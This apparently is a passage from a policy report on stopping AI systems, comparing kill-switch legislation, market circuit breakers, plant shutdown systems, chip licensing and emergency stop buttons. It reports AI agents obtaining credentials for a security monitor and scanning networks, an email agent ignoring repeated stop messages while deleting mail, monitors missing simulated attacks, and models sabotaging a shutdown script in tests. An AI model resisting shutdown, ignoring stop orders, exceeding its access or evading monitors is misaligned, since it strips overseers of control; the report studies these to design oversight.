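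By late October the bill had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that tracks the legislation. At the end of November it was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and he will have to introduce it again.

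### California's veto and Britain's refusal

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability two years earlier. S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would use this capability, and weigh the possible disruption to critical infrastructure. Companies running large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability in some circumstances.

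Unlike the federal bill, S.B. 1047 left the shutdown decision with the developer. No state agency could have ordered a shutdown by itself, although the Attorney General could have sued over a violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The objection about model size also applies to the federal bill's thresholds, though the Secretary could change them each year.

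In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the title describes the main difficulty for any country that imports its AI: superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm it even if it had a kill switch.

This objection is fair if a British switch is meant to protect against a superintelligence developed abroad, but it is less persuasive for ordinary harm. A British agency could order a company in Leeds to stop its agent, or a cloud company to switch off a server in Slough, wherever the model came from. It could also order an American supplier to stop serving British customers, and the supplier would have a reason to obey if it wanted to keep selling in Britain.

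### Objections to a government switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The federal bill gives the decision to the Secretary and lists the actions the Secretary could order. It is least clear on when a halt would be justified, because hiding an action from a monitor could describe anything from a planned escape to a badly written log file. The Secretary would have to judge how serious the incident was, probably with the supplier's help.

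Suppliers would prefer a higher threshold. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, reports that Anthropic has been urging politicians to reserve government shutdowns for models poised to kill more than 50 people. That is five times the number of deaths in the federal bill, but officials could act before anyone had died, because the model would only have to be "poised to" kill. A high threshold reduces needless halts of models that millions of people use, but it would also leave officials unable to stop an agent that was emptying thousands of bank accounts without physically hurting anyone.

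CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1990s US government project to encrypt phone calls while keeping copies of the keys for law enforcement. Critics feared that anyone who obtained those keys could listen in. A researcher found a flaw in the design, and the government eventually abandoned the project.

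The comparison is only partly right, because under the bill officials would send an order to the company, which would operate the controls, so the government would not hold a key or a button. Most of the risk already exists, since large suppliers can cut off any customer today. The objection is stronger if future rules require switches inside power stations or hospital equipment that currently have none, because anyone who stole the command could then stop that equipment too. Officials might also misuse the power for political reasons, as they might any power over a company.

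A halt order may also achieve nothing. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens by imagining an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. The author considers this science fiction. If it did happen, ordering the controllers to halt the system would not help, and officials would have to go to whoever supplies the servers or the electricity.

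In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a rogue AI system. The most suitable case would be a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials had already located, but even then, if companies refused to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

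Other areas of US law offer two procedures for stopping an imminent danger. A workplace safety inspector who finds one cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency may issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first would take too long. The Clean Air Act procedure suits AI better because an agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a petition, and officials would have to justify extending a halt that expires automatically.

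### Paying for a needless halt

A government could also compensate companies for halts that turn out to be needless. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no such compensation, and US courts have generally been reluctant to award it for emergency safety measures. A company that just meets the bill's revenue threshold would lose about $26 million in sales during a halt as long as the one in June, and the largest suppliers would lose many times more.

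When the US government orders a farmer to destroy a flock because of bird flu, it pays for the birds, partly so that farmers will report sick ones early. An AI company that expects a ruinous shutdown has a similar reason to keep quiet about a strange log entry. Compensation might persuade some companies to come forward, which could be worth the cost to an agency that gets most of its information from them. It would also give officials a reason to choose the narrowest order that would work.

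But officials who fear the bill may wait too long, as the FAA did even without that worry, so the money should come from general public funds and not the agency's budget. It is also hard to tell which halts were needless, because when nothing terrible happens after a halt, it may have been unnecessary or it may have worked. A fairer test would be whether the order was reasonable on the evidence officials had at the time. An independent body would have to apply this test, because the agency would seldom find against itself.

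A company that had concealed evidence, or had failed to maintain a narrower way to stop its system, should probably receive no compensation. Anthropic's inability to sort users by nationality would be a difficult case, since no law had required it to collect that information. Customers would need their own claim, because paying the supplier for 19 days of lost sales does not reimburse a caterer that had to hire someone to order the food.

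## Automatic halts under rules fixed in advance

An official deciding whether to halt an AI system usually has incomplete information and a supplier arguing for delay. With a circuit breaker, someone makes the decision in advance by choosing what to measure and the limit at which the system halts. If the caterer had set its payment service to refuse the agent's card once a night's orders passed $3,000, most of the jars would never have left the warehouse.

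The main argument for automatic halts is speed. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its engineers looked for the fault, whereas a program can check a number against a limit in well under a second. Automatic halts also don't depend on a person who could be persuaded to wait or who fears blame. An engineer who stops a profitable system may have to justify the decision later, especially if nothing was wrong, but nobody has to take the blame for a halt triggered at an agreed limit. Setting the limit months in advance, before anyone knows whose system will cross it, also makes it harder to favour a friend or punish a competitor.

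When a circuit breaker halts an AI agent, the authority belongs to whoever sets the limit and whoever may override it. If the head of purchasing sets the limit, the head of purchasing decides how much the agent may waste before it stops, and a limit of $300,000 would mean that it practically never stops. Anyone who can raise the limit can also prevent the halt. Stock exchanges have set such limits since 1988, sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

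### Moving the limit

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that it was much better to plan coordinated halts in advance than to wait for trading to break down. The exchanges adopted their first market-wide halts a year after the crash. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the US exchanges with industry advisers, traces how those halts have changed since.

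| Adopted | First limit | Second limit | Third limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (then 12%): one hour | 400 points (then 19%): two hours | None |
| 1996–97 | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: 60 minutes | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to an hour | 20%: up to two hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

Because the early limits were set in index points, they became tighter in percentage terms as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points stopped trading for half an hour. The fall was only 4.54%, and the market had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, prices fell about 200 points more in 24 minutes, reaching the second limit, which closed the market for the day. The regulator's staff later found little evidence that trading had been breaking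 down before the first halt.

The exchanges responded by raising the limits, which then proved too high. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% in roughly a quarter of an hour and rebounded within minutes, and some shares briefly traded at one cent. The fall never reached the first limit of 10%, which in any case did not apply after 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32. A narrower mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did trigger at about 2:45, pausing trading for five seconds in a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The fall ended at about the same time.

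Under the current rule, the exchanges measure each day's fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. The exchanges also introduced limits for individual shares, so they can pause trading in one collapsing share without halting the whole market.

The 7% limit halted the market four times in ten days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading as planned, but the Chicago exchange did not receive the automatic message. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped the related futures by hand about a minute later, by which time some 4,400 contracts had traded. The mechanism also relies on one private company to calculate the index, and the MWCB Working Group recommended a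 second, independent calculation.

The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were evaluating their own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen hardest. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and suggested that the market would probably have been fine without them.

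### China's four days

China introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached the second limit less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, so the market was open for about a minute between them.

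The Chinese authorities suspended the stock market circuit breaker from the next day. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that a spokesman for the regulator denied the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good. Analysts blamed the breaker's limits for being too low and too close together. US officials had found the same fault in their own rule after October 1997.

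The breaker may also have encouraged the selling. An investor who expects the market to close for the day has a reason to sell now, even at a poor price. Each sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect, and *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) set out an early theory of it.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, investors dislike being stuck with shares they cannot sell, so prices must fall further to attract buyers as a halt approaches. The researchers then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the index neared a limit, price swings grew at an accelerating rate, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. They conclude that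 a breaker can leave investors better off when much of the trading is irrational speculation, and worse off when people mostly trade to share risk.

Tests on other markets have had mixed results. In China, Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely near the limit, although the general trend and ordinary volatility did not change. Jumps did not become more likely in a comparison period without the breaker, which supports the magnet effect, but the breaker existed for only four trading days. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges and found that trading instead slowed as an interruption approached. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices moved faster towards the limit, but trading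 volume fell in most cases, which doesn't look much like a rush to sell.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at the 7% limit either. It reasoned that the limit had not been attracting prices, because the S&P 500 kept falling after trading resumed. But investors could have hurried to sell before the halt and still had reasons to sell after it, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement. European investors faced a short interruption, while Chinese investors near the 7% limit risked being unable to sell until the next day. If length does explain it, a short first halt is fairly safe, and the limit that triggers any longer halt should be well beyond the limit for the first.

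A purchasing agent that has confused cases with jars will not order faster because it is near a limit. A more capable agent that can see its remaining budget might respond to the limit by placing orders early or spreading them over several accounts. An operator could hide the exact limit from the agent but would still have to set one, and the exchanges' experience offers limited help. The US circuit breaker has halted trading on only five days since 1988, and Chen told Vereckey that regulators had designed such rules largely by "intuition and trial and error".

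### Kill functions for trading programs

Financial regulators also require halts that stop one firm's programs and leave the rest of the market open. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which program, trader or client sent each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. Before deploying a program, the firm must set limits on the price, value and number of its orders.

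The firm's compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. This gives someone outside the trading desk a way to stop the desk's programs, much as a range safety officer can destroy a rocket that someone else launched.

The exchange has a kill function too. European Union rules allow it to cancel a firm's waiting orders in three situations: the firm asks because it cannot delete them itself, the orders are erroneous duplicates, or the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm. The exchange can suspend a firm on its own initiative or at the request of the firm, the regulator, or a company that guarantees the firm's trades and would lose money if the firm collapsed. If the caterer's purchasing platform had similar powers and duties, the caterer could ask it to cancel the six queued orders. Neither kill function reverses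 a completed trade.

European exchanges must also automatically reject any single order above a set price, value or volume. A firm can ask for an exception, which must be temporary and apply to a specific order or set of orders. This would suit the caterer's wedding order. The platform would reject the order for 4,800 jars, the head of purchasing would ask for an exception and explain that 600 guests were coming, and the ordinary limit would still apply to the next order.

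Temporary exceptions can easily become permanent. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which supervises US brokers, expects a firm to record why it changed a limit and to make sure that a temporary change reverts. It also criticises firms that let an exchange set their financial limits without their involvement, because the broker is supposed to keep control.

At the New York Stock Exchange, a trading firm and the clearing firm that guarantees its trades can each set limits on the trading firm and choose what happens when it crosses one, according to a rule filing published by the SEC, the US market regulator. The exchange can send a warning, block new orders, or cancel orders until the firm has permission to trade again. It acts on the clearing firm's instructions only if the trading firm has consented, according to another SEC document. An AI supplier and an operator could similarly each set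 limits on an agent, with the operator agreeing beforehand to let the supplier enforce its own limits.

### The shutdown layer in a chemical plant

Chemical engineers know better than stock exchanges where to set the limit for an automatic halt. In a reactor that has to stay cool, an ordinary control system adjusts the flow of coolant. If the temperature keeps rising, an alarm alerts the operators. If they don't fix the problem and the temperature reaches a higher limit, a separate shutdown system closes the feed and starts emergency cooling, in an order that engineers chose when they designed the plant. They set that limit far enough below the temperature at which the reaction would run away to give the valves time to move.

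The shutdown system has its own sensors, computer and valves, so a fault in the control system does not disable it. Many of the valves need electricity or compressed air to stay in their normal position, and a spring moves them to the safe position if the supply fails. After a shutdown, someone usually has to reset the system by hand.

An AI operator could similarly keep the breaker separate from the agent. A breaker that reads the agent's own log, or runs on a server the agent can control, may fail along with the rest of the system. OpenAI's agents, for example, obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

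Even a separate shutdown system needs maintenance. In December 2005, a gauge stuck at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London while petrol was flowing into a storage tank. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position, so it did nothing. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

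Staff sometimes have to disable a shutdown device, for example to test it or start up the plant. Good practice is to require written approval and a time limit, and to have someone watch the reading while the device is off. Whoever gives that approval can switch off the protection for the whole plant, so that person shouldn't be a manager whose bonus depends on output.

### What a breaker could measure in an agent

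Spending is the easiest thing to measure because a payment service can count it exactly, outside the agent's control. The service can set separate limits on the size of each order, the total spent per hour and the number of orders per minute. But an agent can do a lot of damage without spending anything, for instance by deleting a customer database.

An operator could also count attempts at access, including refused requests, connections to unfamiliar machines, and uses of credentials that the task does not require. A purchasing agent should make very few, so the limit could be low. A low limit would probably have caught OpenAI's agents in June, when they were scanning the internal network. The same limit would be a nuisance for a programming agent, which may get dozens of refusals because of badly configured permissions. The limit would also miss an agent that uses stolen credentials, because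 the systems it enters would accept them.

A monitor, usually another AI model, can look for harm that a simple count would miss. It scores the agent's behaviour, and a breaker could trip when the score is high enough. But the monitor may not score the same behaviour consistently. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and the other 20 never. For the 12 it sometimes caught, whether a breaker tripped would have depended partly on luck. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed.

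OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If software replaces the staff who now respond to alerts, their authority will pass to the people who define "severe", who will have to decide without knowing the details of each case. Axios reports that Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether monitors can recognise sabotage than into automatic shutdown.

Chen advises stock exchanges to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly rather than rely on price alone. An AI operator could similarly combine several measurements. An exact count, such as spending, could trigger a halt by itself. A high monitor score could pause one session or withdraw the agent's riskiest permissions while a person reviews what happened. This would limit the damage from a false alarm, but neither check would stop an agent that fooled the monitor and stayed within its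 budget.

### Permission that runs out

An ordinary breaker cannot halt the system if the breaker fails or loses its connection. A dead man's switch instead lets the system run only while somebody keeps renewing its permission. The name comes from the pedal that a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving. The caterer's daily permit, which any two of three people sign, would work this way.

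Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the same idea into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as directing data left or right. The process has four steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser.
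2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and when none is left, the block stops doing its part of the work.

An old licence can't be reused because each new request contains a different number. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

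The design is a proposal, intended mainly for large numbers of stolen or diverted chips. It would be a poor way to stop the caterer's agent, since every other program on the chip would stop too. Stopping them all might be justified if a dangerous system were running where no supplier or cloud company could reach it.

Petrie does not settle who should issue the licences, but suggests domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for licensing under a company's own policies. The choice matters more than for an ordinary halt order, because whoever issues the licences can stop the chips by doing nothing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would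 have to find that an incident had occurred, and the company could go to court. A regulator that failed to answer a renewal request might never have to give a reason. Governments that adopt such chips should treat a refusal, or a long silence, as a halt order that the operator can appeal.

A cut cable, a cyberattack or a war might also make the authoriser unreachable. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. An earlier plan, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would let chips store spare licences. Longer licences and spares both delay a deliberate halt. A chip with m spare licences, each lasting T days at normal use, can keep running for up to (m + 1) × T days after the authoriser decides to stop it. With three-day licences and two spares, that is nine days. Daily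 licences with no spares reduce the delay to at most one day, but a day's outage at the authoriser would then stop every chip that depends on it.

Losing the secret key would be worse than an outage, because nobody could renew the chips again. A thief who copied the key could renew them indefinitely. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign. Requiring more signatures protects against theft but makes it more likely that a required signer will be unreachable.

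Renewal is also worthless if it takes no thought. In January 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, in Australia, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs probably kept the dead man's pedal down. The train derailed on a bend at high speed, killing seven people. Many trains now require the driver to respond to a signal every so often, which an unconscious person cannot do. An engineer who has to approve the same permit every morning will eventually write a script to do it. To prevent this, the caterer might ask the signer to enter the previous day's total spending.

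A system does not have to stop completely when nobody renews its permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers letting an unlicensed chip run at reduced capacity. The caterer's agent could still count the stock and place the usual bread order, but not buy anything else. An agent that controls a reactor's cooling should never simply stop because an official can't be reached to renew its permit. It should hand over to a simpler controller or to plant staff who have practised running the cooling without it.

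## Users and bystanders who can stop the system themselves

The person nearest the harm is often the first to notice it. A circuit breaker responds only to the measurement its designers chose, but a person beside an escalator can see that it has caught somebody's sleeve and press the stop button a second later, even if nobody anticipated that problem. If stopping the machine requires a password, a senior job title or a call to the supplier, the stop may come too late. Perez notes that the international standard for emergency stops requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override everything else the machine is doing.

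Few AI agents have anything comparable to an emergency stop button that anyone nearby can press. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child. The child can see the smoke but can't stop the agent without an account or an emergency stop button on the oven.

How freely people should be able to stop a system depends on whose work they interrupt. Someone who halts their own agent mostly disrupts their own work. A cook who halts a caterer's ordering agent stops it for the whole kitchen. A pedestrian who halts a delivery robot has no contract with its operator and does not know who is waiting for the parcel.

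### Twenty minutes at Davis station

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened round his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about a dozen people walked past before somebody called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside him. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

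The riders had the right and the ability to stop the escalator. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stressed afterwards that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, and began a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. The MBTA told WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) that this time the person ahead pressed the button, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

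Two incidents are thin evidence that the campaign worked. The February death had been in the news for months by then, and the coverage may have taught riders as much as the posters did. Riders had also used the buttons before. When an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards in 2021 and injured nine people, a passenger found the button and pressed it, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. That emergency was obvious because people were screaming and falling on top of each other, whereas a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn may have looked drunk or asleep.

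People are probably more willing to help than the Davis video suggests. Perez cites a 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who examined security camera footage of public conflicts in several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten of them. Even at Davis, two people pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on. They seem to have noticed that he needed help but not that the machine needed stopping. Someone who sees an AI agent do something odd could easily make the same mistake and argue with it instead of looking for the off switch.

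### Pranks and penalties

If anyone can press a stop button, people will sometimes press it without good reason. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear that pranksters would injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In London, railway byelaws forbid stopping an escalator except in an emergency and set a fine of up to £1,000 for doing so.

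A fine deters only people who expect to be identified. In 1997 Maryland's highest court refused to presume that a department store was at fault when its escalator stopped suddenly and injured a customer. Perez cites the case to show that open access to a stop button makes responsibility hard to trace, since anyone present could have pressed it.

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and they published instructions. Waymo, one of the two companies affected, called this vandalism and threatened to report it to the police. The protesters thought the cars were dangerous and would not have considered themselves pranksters. But the cars they stopped were doing nothing wrong at the time, and a passenger could have been on the way to hospital.

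Making robotaxis impossible for strangers to stop would be worse than putting up with pranks. In January 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove into the scene of a San Francisco fire and headed for the hoses, and firefighters could not stop it until they broke its front window. A more sensible design would let a stranger hold the car in place for a minute or two while a remote operator looks through its cameras. The operator could release it if nothing was wrong, so a prank would cause only a short delay, and firefighters could stop the car without breaking a window. Similarly, a passenger alarm on a train alerts the driver, who can judge where it is safe to stop.

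An operator can give its own staff and customers more freedom to halt the system than it gives bystanders, because it knows who they are. It can record each halt and warn anyone who abuses the button, but it should penalize only deliberate misuse. If an employee is penalized for a mistaken halt, the next one who sees something strange will wait for somebody else to press the button.

### The cord at Toyota

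For decades, Toyota's assembly workers have been able to stop the production line. A worker who finds a fault pulls a cord above the line or, in some newer plants, presses a button. This switches on a light and a tune, and a team leader comes over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, then stops automatically unless the leader has solved the problem and pulled the cord again.

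The worker who pulls the cord therefore only has to notice a loose bolt. The leader makes the harder decision of whether the bolt is worth halting the factory, and has to make it quickly because the line will stop if the leader does nothing.

In *Toyota Kata* (2009), Mike Rother describes a plant where workers normally pulled the cord about 1,000 times a shift. When the number fell to 700, the plant's president called a meeting of all employees. He warned that they might be having problems without asking for help, and reminded them to pull the cord every time. If there really were fewer problems, he wanted managers to reduce the plant's spare stock until the pulls returned to about 1,000.

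Other carmakers found that installing a cord was not enough. By one widely repeated comparison, workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice. The Toyota figure is hard to reconcile with Rother's, and plants may count pulls differently, but a truck plant is unlikely to have only two problems a week. The usual explanation is that Ford's workers had learned over many years to distrust how management would react if they stopped the line.

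The caterer could give every cook a button that holds new orders and alerts the head of purchasing. If the head of purchasing doesn't release the orders within ten minutes, the agent stays off. A cook who had never seen the order log could have pressed it when the first absurd delivery arrived. The head of purchasing would have to thank the cook even when the delivery turned out to be legitimate, such as a large order for a wedding.

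### The right to stop work

Dangerous industries give workers a stronger right on paper. Since 2013 US rules have required offshore oil companies to let anyone on a rig stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The government adopted them after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, but workers on that rig already had permission to stop an unsafe job. The New York Times reported in July 2010 that, in a survey of the crew shortly before the explosion, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal.

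On 6 August 2012, staff at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe. Chevron's policy allowed any employee to stop unsafe work, and the US Chemical Safety Board later found that some employees had suggested shutting the unit down. The unit kept running for more than two hours while staff and firefighters gathered round the leak. Then the pipe ruptured, and a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour engulfed 19 workers before catching fire. All of them escaped, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment.

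In response, Perez explains, California now requires its refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The authority is divided because shutting down a refinery in the wrong order is dangerous. But some employees at Richmond had already more or less recommended a shutdown, so the change will help only if operators are more willing to listen. US workers elsewhere have a more limited right, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, to refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. The machine can keep running after a worker refuses.

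Companies seldom publish how often workers use their right to stop work, so most of the research relies on interviews and observation. The title of a 2018 paper by Weber, MacGregor, Provan and Rae, *"We Can Stop Work, but Then Nothing Gets Done"*, sums up fairly well what mainly discourages workers from using it. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) found in *Deciding to Stop Work or Deciding How Work Is Done?* that workers often deal with a hazard by changing how they do the job. Where formal stoppages are rare, workers may therefore still be making many informal adjustments, which could be sensible or risky.

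An office worker who wants to halt an AI agent will also find it hard to justify doing so, and will have less evidence than a worker who can point to a leaking pipe. If a sales assistant stops an agent that seems to be misleading customers, the lost sales will appear in that week's figures, but there will be no record of the complaints the assistant prevented.

### An inbox in February

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people want. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to her email. It ran on a Mac mini at her home, and she messaged it from her phone. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so.

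She had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was so much larger that the agent reached the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. To make room, the software replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Yue believes that the summary left out her instruction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting emails in bulk.

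Yue's screenshots show that she told the agent to stop several times, in messages that included "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and ended all its processes by hand. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who overstated the loss, saying the agent had deleted her "entire inbox".

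All the published accounts rely on Yue's posts, and she has said she doesn't fully understand the cause. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings, but thought she might have missed one. Her description of what stopped the agent is consistent across the accounts and plausible, because ending the processes shut down the program that was carrying out the deletions.

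3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw already had a built-in stop command, a message consisting only of the word "stop". If so, her messages failed because they contained other words. OpenClaw's release notes from later that month list "stop openclaw" and "please stop" among newly recognised phrases, and allow for exclamation marks. This is an improvement because the model no longer has to interpret those phrases. But a person watching their email disappear shouldn't need to remember approved phrases, and a large button on the phone would have been easier.

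Yue was also lucky that the computer was in her home. If the agent had been running on a rented server, she would have had to log in to the cloud company's website first. Afterwards the agent apologised and recorded a rule in its memory to get explicit approval before acting. A rule in a memory file should survive compaction better than a message does, but it is still an instruction that the model might not follow. Removing the agent's permission to delete email would have been safer.

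### What agents let their users do

The large suppliers give users ways to supervise and interrupt their agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it promised that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and that users could interrupt it, take over its browser or stop a task at any point. Users had to watch the agent carry out some critical tasks, such as sending an email. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, normally asks before editing a file or running a command, and the user can interrupt it with the Escape key.

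Permission requests become less effective as people get used to saying yes. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so people learn to stop reading them.

Many users eventually turn off an agent's requests for permission. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is encouraging evidence that people will use a stop control when it takes only one keypress. But most interruptions were probably to correct the agent or add something, and programmers are unusually good at telling when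 a program is going wrong.

Smaller suppliers often document very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, reviewed 30 deployed agents and looked for 240 pieces of safety information about them. Perez notes that 135 of these were not publicly available, and that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The index found no documented way to stop some agents that act by themselves, and for some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. An undocumented stop button may exist, but users cannot look it up when they need it quickly.

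Even when people can tell an agent to stop, it may not obey. In the test described earlier, asking an agent to stop mid-task usually failed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which were working through a set of tasks when they were warned that their computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script to finish the work, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Perez cautions that such tests are artificial and don't show how common the behaviour is. In a set of more realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%, though that rate would still be unacceptable for an escalator's emergency stop.

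CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, recommends a control that switches off only the AI component and leaves the rest of the product working. A driver who switches off Tesla's Autopilot, for example, can still drive the car. The guide also suggests adding a rollback. It warns that the product will then work only as well as the non-AI parts that take over, and that switching back and forth may disrupt a system that has to react in real time.

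### Chatbots that must warn but need not stop

A companion chatbot is a program designed to act as a friend or partner. Perez counts thirteen statutes on conversational AI and companion chatbots in twelve US states, and includes none of them among the laws with a binding requirement to stop a system.

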